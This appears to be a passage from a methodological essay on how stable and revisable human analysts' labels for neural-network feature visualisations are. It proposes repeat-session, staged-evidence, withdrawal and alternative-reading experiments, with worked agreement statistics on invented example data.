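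The main difference is that analysts can run tests. The students had no firefighters to observe, and the debriefing told them only to ignore what they had read. An analyst can put a photograph of a fur coat through the network and measure the activation within seconds. This provides new evidence, which changed beliefs about twice as much as an equally strong retraction in the experiment with the truth ball and the noise balls. An analyst whose label fails a test may therefore revise it more readily than the students revised their theory. This is an inference from other people doing other tasks, and it assumes that the analyst runs the test. Some analysts may not, like the AI developers who stopped looking after a few examples when they could have checked more.

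How the stakes affect analysts is less clear. The students had read about only two cases, in a subject that hardly concerned them, and Anderson and colleagues were struck that even a theory with so little support persisted. Analysts usually have more evidence, which can justify some resistance to a single odd result. They may also have published the label or built a larger account of the network on it. Their professional reputation gives them a reason to correct mistakes before somebody else does, but it also makes those mistakes more embarrassing to admit.

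Colleagues can help correct a reading, as when researchers in one study checked and revised one another's labels for thousands of features. But Hardwicke et al., who examined how later papers cite a psychology finding after a replication has strongly contradicted it, conclude that such a result doesn't necessarily prompt researchers to correct themselves. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports that the public's continued belief in an invalidated finding depends critically on what journal editors and the original authors do.

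A label in a shared catalogue can spread in a similar way, although neither of these works concerns labels on units, which are usually much easier to check than a psychological finding. Someone who looks up a unit and finds "crosswalk" may never see the 28.9%, and may keep using the label after everyone who examined the evidence, including the label's author, has stopped believing it.

Anderson and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a remedy that analysts could easily adopt. Researchers could ask people after the debriefing to explain why the opposite theory might be true, or ask at the outset for reasons supporting each side. An analyst who has labelled a unit "dog head" would then have to say why a network might need a unit for fur, and which photographs would activate it. This could make the analyst less attached to the first explanation, and it would also help an analyst who had never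 thought of "fur".

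## How to test the stability of readings

No published study appears to have asked the same people to read the same feature visualisations on two separate days. The closest evidence comes from Borowski and colleagues, whose participants repeated a few choices between photographs at the end of a session, when many still remembered the trials.

Other studies have asked people to put their readings into words. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a method for making clearer visualisations, ran a study with 58 people that included describing synthetic images in a word or short phrase. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recruited 21 people to write down what two sparse autoencoder features responded to. Both studies used the answers to judge the images or the features. The researchers would have had to ask the same people again to judge how consistent they were.

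*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that asking people the same question again takes time and money. It follows Klaus Krippendorff in distinguishing stability (one person's consistency over time) from reproducibility (agreement between people) and accuracy (closeness to a standard). Stability affects the other two, because people who are inconsistent over time also tend to disagree with each other and with the standard.

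Four proposed experiments could supply the missing evidence on how stable these readings are. Researchers have already used most of the methods on other material, such as ambiguous photographs, line drawings and old manuscripts.

### Reading the same pictures twice

In the simplest experiment, analysts describe 100 feature visualisations, then describe them again about six weeks later. For the second session, the researchers shuffle the order, mix in 50 new pictures, and don't remind the analysts of their earlier answers. The analysts learn nothing new about the units between sessions, so the experiment measures repeatability.

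A low score would be more informative than a high one. Analysts who often change their labels without new evidence can't have very persistent readings, but a high score wouldn't show how analysts would respond to a counterexample.

Some inconsistency is normal. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that people gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Feature visualisations are stranger than most texts, so a similar rate wouldn't be surprising.

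Memory could make readings look more repeatable than they are, because an analyst may recall writing "dog head" and write it again without looking carefully. Researchers could ask after each answer whether the analyst remembers the picture. However, the most memorable pictures are probably also the clearest, so analysts might label them more consistently even without remembering what they wrote. A better check is to replace some pictures in the second session with new ones of the same units, optimised from different starting noise, so that the analyst has no earlier label for those pictures to remember. But the new picture may differ in content from the old one, which would give the analyst a good reason to change the label.

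The first session can also make people more consistent in the second. In *The psychological reality of picture name agreement*, Balatsou, Fischer-Baum and Oppenheim (2021) had 25 students name 525 line drawings aloud, then name them all again one to two weeks later. The names students used the second time depended partly on how common each name was among other speakers and partly on what they had said before. In a second experiment with three sessions, people's earlier choices predicted the names they used in the third session better than those they used in the second. The researchers propose that each use of a name makes it easier to retrieve.

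The 50 extra pictures would help to detect whether labelling a picture strengthens an analyst's reading of it. If the analysts came back for a third session, researchers could measure how consistent their labels were between the second and third sessions, and compare the pictures labelled in all three sessions with those that were new in the second. If the analysts were more consistent about the older pictures, labelling had probably strengthened their readings.

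### Counting the changes

Suppose that one analyst sorts 100 units into "object" and "texture" in both sessions, with these invented results:

| | "Object" in second session | "Texture" in second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Object" in first session | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| "Texture" in first session | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The analyst gives the same answer for 80 units, so the raw agreement is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.72 × 0.68 for "object" plus 0.28 × 0.32 for "texture", or 0.58. Cohen's kappa works for one person's two sessions just as it does for two people:

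κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The analyst's labelling is therefore about halfway between random and perfectly consistent. With only 100 units, the estimate is rough, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the analyst had labelled 78 units "object" both times and only two "texture" both times, with the same 20 changes, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but expected agreement would rise to 0.79 and kappa would fall to 0.06. With so few textures, the analyst has little chance to show that they can recognise one consistently. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table and try to include many units of each type.

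The table also shows the direction of the changes. A split of 12 to 8 could easily be chance. If all 20 units had moved from "object" to "texture", the analyst would probably have changed their mind about something general, such as how much fur a picture needs before it counts as a texture, while their view of each unit may have stayed the same. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, use the term "concept evolution" for when a person's idea of a category changes and their labels become inconsistent as a result.

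Broad categories hide some changes in how people read a unit. If an analyst reads a unit as "dog head" in March and "car bonnet" in May, both readings are recorded as "object". More specific labels would reveal the change, but they also give people more ways to be inconsistent.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found that one part of an interpretation can be much more repeatable than another. An expert divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa for the three myths was 0.73, 0.66 and 0.47 for the segment boundaries, but 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17 for the labels.

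The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low scores for labels. The changes were also not entirely random. In two of the myths, a function that began at one point in one reading tended to begin one step earlier or later in another. Still, the study had one reader and unusual texts, and Shvets presents it as a case study of a method.

Analysts might show a similar pattern, so they should label the picture and also mark the part that supports their label. Someone might circle the same patch in both sessions but call it "dog head" the first time and "fur" the second. Shvets also recommends a retest after a short interval. If an analyst changes as many labels after an hour as after six weeks, the pictures are probably ambiguous to them at any given moment, and their views may not have changed over the weeks.

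### Comparing descriptions

Analysts usually describe units in their own words, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a change. Balatsou and colleagues treated "boat" and "a boat" as the same name, and likewise "toe" and "toes", but they counted "plane" and "aeroplane" as different. This last distinction is sensible in a study of word choice but too strict for readings, because an analyst who switches from "plane" to "aeroplane" has made the same claim about the unit.

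A program could score how similar two descriptions are in meaning, but vague descriptions tend to do well on such measures, as the success of the label "depictions" showed. Krippendorff's alpha can correct for this. Tomsett and colleagues, who used it to compare rankings of saliency methods, give the formula

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can choose how to measure disagreement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a long annotation task. It treats each answer as a set and uses the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the items in two sets that appear in only one of them.

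For example, an analyst might mention a dog, a head and fur in the first session, but only a dog and fur in the second. One of the three items appears in only one description, so the distance is 0.33. If that is the average for all the analyst's units, and descriptions paired at random have an average distance of 0.90, alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.90, or 0.63. Another analyst might write "animal texture" for almost everything. The distance between sessions might then be only 0.05, but the distance between random pairs might be 0.06, which gives an alpha of 0.17. Alpha is low because this analyst's two descriptions of the same unit are barely more alike than descriptions paired at random.

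Researchers can test stability without comparing wording by asking people to sort pictures into groups. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave five people activation maps from photographs of 12 bird species, about 1,500 maps in all. Participants grouped the maps that seemed to show the same thing and could name the groups, merge them, move maps between them or leave out confusing maps. The researchers compared how far different people's groups overlapped and reported significant agreement.

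The same method would work for one person in two sessions. For every pair of pictures, researchers would record whether the analyst grouped them together in each session, then calculate kappa over the pairs. Renaming a group from "dog heads" to "canine faces" would not lower kappa, but splitting it into spaniels and terriers would, even though the new reading only refines the old one. Sorting also can't reveal a change from "dog heads" to "fur" if the same pictures fit both.

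Predictions can reveal whether an analyst's reading has changed. After participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* had described a feature, they rated how strongly it would respond to each of 16 parts of ten photographs. If an analyst's two descriptions lead to the same predictions, they probably express the same reading. This method is thorough but slow. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete two features, so 100 features would take more than 20 hours per session. Researchers could save time by using only photographs for which the likely readings lead to different predictions. For example, photographs of a fur coat and a plastic dog would separate the reading "fur" from the reading "dog".

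With any method, researchers should ask analysts separately what they see and what they think the unit responds to. The annotators in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* had to answer only the first question.

### One person twice or two people once

A kappa of 0.52 between one analyst's earlier and later readings is hard to interpret without knowing how well different analysts agree. If different analysts also reach 0.52, the analyst agrees with their own earlier reading no more than with another analyst's, and there is little sign that anyone has a reading of their own. If different analysts reach only 0.20, each person probably has a fairly settled reading that others don't share.

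In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) showed people still images from online videos and asked how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that each came from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding or a medical procedure. Five months later, five of the most active participants rated 60 of their images again. The average rank correlation between a person's old and new ratings was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people's ratings.

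We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the difference between people's ratings is noise. Suppose each rating combines what everyone sees in the image, what is peculiar to that person, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Two people's ratings share only the first part (a correlation of 0.673), while one person's two ratings share the first two (0.788). If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, about 67% of the variation is common to everyone, 12% is personal (0.788 minus 0.673) and 21% is noise. Noise is therefore nearly two-thirds of the variation that people don't share, and a study that asked each person only once could have mistaken much of it for real differences of opinion.

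The calculation probably overstates the personal part. The five people who returned had passed a screening test and done more of the work than most, so they may have been unusually consistent. The figure for different people, by contrast, covers all the participants. Sanders and colleagues suggest that people also differed in where they looked, what they knew and how they estimated probabilities. Analysts might differ in the same ways, for example if one looks at the eyes in a visualisation and another looks at the fur.

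In Brenner and Sablatnig (2021), *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images*, 20 specialists marked the text in images of old manuscripts and estimated how much of it they could read. The test contained 250 images, with five shown twice to measure consistency. The researchers divided each image into small squares and scored each square from 0 to 5. Excluding squares that a person marked as empty both times, 62.2% received the same score twice, and the average difference was 0.469.

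Brenner and Sablatnig also estimated where the variation in scores came from. Differences between areas of the image accounted for 69%, and general differences between people, such as a tendency to call everything readable, for only 4%. The remaining 26% includes both inconsistency within a person and disagreements about particular areas. Most of the disagreement between analysts would probably fall into this last part, since one can say "dog head" and another "fur" about the same picture without differing in any general way. To separate such disagreements from inconsistency, researchers would have to show each analyst many pictures twice, not just five.

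| Material | Same person | Time between readings | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills from videos | Rank correlation of 0.788 | Five months | Rank correlation of 0.673 |
| Manuscripts | 62.2% of scores identical | Same test | Reliability of one person's scores 0.668 |
| Sumerian myths | Kappa of 0.17 to 0.29 for labels | Five weeks to ten months | Not measured |
| Feature visualisations | Not measured over separate days | None | Kappa of at most 0.40 when predicting responses |

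The rows use different measures, so the numbers can't be compared directly. The manuscript repeats also came within a single test, so people could have remembered some of their earlier answers.

A group can be much more consistent than its members. The average score of all 20 manuscript specialists had an estimated reliability of 0.976, compared with 0.668 for one person. In the drawing experiment, the share of people who used the most common name for each picture hardly changed between sessions, with a correlation of 0.92. If a laboratory surveyed its analysts twice and found that 60% said "dog head" each time, many of them could still have changed their answers.

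### Adding evidence in stages

Researchers could test whether readings respond to evidence by presenting it in stages. Analysts would see a feature visualisation, then the photographs that activate the unit most, then counterexamples, such as a picture of fur with no head that activates the unit strongly. At each stage, they would write down their reading and divide 100% among that reading, its rivals and "something else". Before moving on, they would also estimate how likely the next result would be if each reading were correct. Researchers could then use the analysts' own estimates to score how responsive their readings were to the evidence.

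Another group would see the photographs before the visualisation, and a third would see everything at once. By the end, all three groups would have the same evidence, so their readings should be the same on average. Suppose that 45% of those who began with the visualisation still say "dog head", compared with 25% of those who began with the photographs. With 100 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the gap would be good evidence that first impressions persist. If the groups finish with similar readings and their confidence changes by about as much as it should, their readings are open to revision.

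Pesenti and colleagues used a similar comparison in their experiments with blurred faces. They calculated that they needed at least 330 people, each judging 40 images, for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect. Finding that many experts on neural networks would be hard, but lay people might be suitable instead, since they predicted units' responses about as well as experts did in Borowski and colleagues' experiment.

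People who report their confidence after every stage may guess that the researchers want it to change. Researchers can check for this by showing final photographs that support the first reading for some units and irrelevant ones for others. An analyst who becomes less confident every time is probably trying to please. But writing down an early answer may also make people reluctant to abandon it. Researchers could measure this effect with another group that sees the same stages but answers only at the end.

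Confidence ratings need clear instructions too. Sanders and colleagues told participants to give 0% only if an image contained things that couldn't appear together at the event, and 100% only if its contents could belong to no other event. Without similar guidance, a drop from 80% to 60% might mean only that an analyst had started using the scale differently.

An analyst could defend a vague reading against every counterexample, so researchers should ask analysts at the start for a photograph that would prove their reading wrong. They should also let analysts give two labels, because some units are polysemantic. An analyst who adds "car bonnets" to "dog heads" after seeing a car bonnet may have revised the reading correctly.

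### Withdrawing the picture

Withdrawing the evidence for a reading leaves much less room for argument about how far the reading should change than presenting a counterexample does. In the third experiment, analysts see a picture of a dog's head and are told that it belongs to unit 212. Half of them explain in writing why a network might need such a unit, and the others spend the same time on an unrelated task. Some analysts in each half then learn that there was a mix-up and the picture came from a different unit. Finally, everyone predicts whether unit 212 will respond strongly to a new photograph of a dog's head.

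A comparison group sees the same picture but knows from the start that it belongs to another unit. The group is needed because the picture may still be a reason to think that the network has units for dog heads and that unit 212 might be one of them. Analysts whose evidence has been withdrawn should make the same predictions as this group. If more of them expect unit 212 to respond, their reading has persisted.

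This design could settle a question that the firefighter experiments left open, whether writing an explanation strengthens a belief from the start or makes it harder to correct. Invented results show how. Suppose that 30% of the comparison group expect a strong response, and that the other groups answer as follows:

| | Picture not withdrawn | Picture withdrawn | Share of the picture's effect that remains |
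|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an explanation | 90% | 60% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Wrote nothing | 70% | 50% | 20/40 = 50% |

After the withdrawal, the group that wrote an explanation is further from 30% than the group that didn't. But the picture had also moved the first group further initially, and its effect fell by half in both groups. Writing would then have strengthened the reading without making it harder to correct. If the group that wrote an explanation had stayed at 80% after the withdrawal, five-sixths of the effect would have remained, and the explanation would probably be part of the reason.

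Some analysts may not believe the correction. Having just learned that one statement was false, they could reasonably suspect the next, and their refusal to change their reading would then reflect distrust of the researchers. Showing them the correct file for unit 212, with its picture missing, would help, as would asking at the end what they had believed. Other analysts may guess the purpose of the experiment and say "I don't know" because it seems to be the right answer. Asking for predictions about several photographs, mixed with questions about other units, would make it harder to give the expected answers deliberately.

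### Asking for a second reading

The last experiment tests whether analysts can choose how they read a picture. After giving a reading, each analyst has two minutes to find another that fits the same picture, mark the parts that support it, and name a photograph that would distinguish the two. The analyst then tries to see the picture the new way for 30 seconds, pressing a key whenever the first reading returns.

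The key presses measure only control over seeing-as, so researchers should ask separately how confident the analyst is in each reading of the unit. If the analyst becomes more confident in whichever reading they were told to adopt, without new evidence, the request has influenced their judgement, and they may not have had much of a belief to begin with.

Researchers could take the alternative readings from the repeat sessions. If 40% of analysts say "dog head" and 35% say "fur", researchers can check whether those who said "dog head" suggest "fur" when asked for another reading. Balatsou and colleagues describe two explanations of why speakers differ over "couch" and "sofa". Each speaker might choose between both words every time, or each might have a settled preference and never consider the other word. Analysts who readily find the rival reading resemble the speakers in the first explanation,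 at least in having both options available. Those who can't find it may be keeping their label because they can't think of another.

People can nearly always invent a second reading when a researcher asks for one. An analyst who offers "possibly a carpet" may be obliging the researcher without seeing a carpet. To check for this, researchers could include some pictures that almost everyone reads the same way. If analysts find second readings for these just as quickly as for the other pictures, the answers are weak evidence of what they can see. Researchers could also give the picture and the second reading to someone else and ask them to mark the parts that support it. If they mark the same parts as the first analyst, the reading has at least some basis in the picture.

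Finally, researchers could test whether people revise a reading more readily once they have thought of an alternative. Half of the analysts would look for an alternative, while the others would spend the same two minutes adding detail to their first reading. Both groups would then see the fur photograph. If those who had looked for an alternative revised their reading much more, many labels probably persist because nothing else has occurred to the analyst. If both groups barely revised their readings, there would have to be another reason, perhaps that they didn't think the photograph counted strongly against "dog head".
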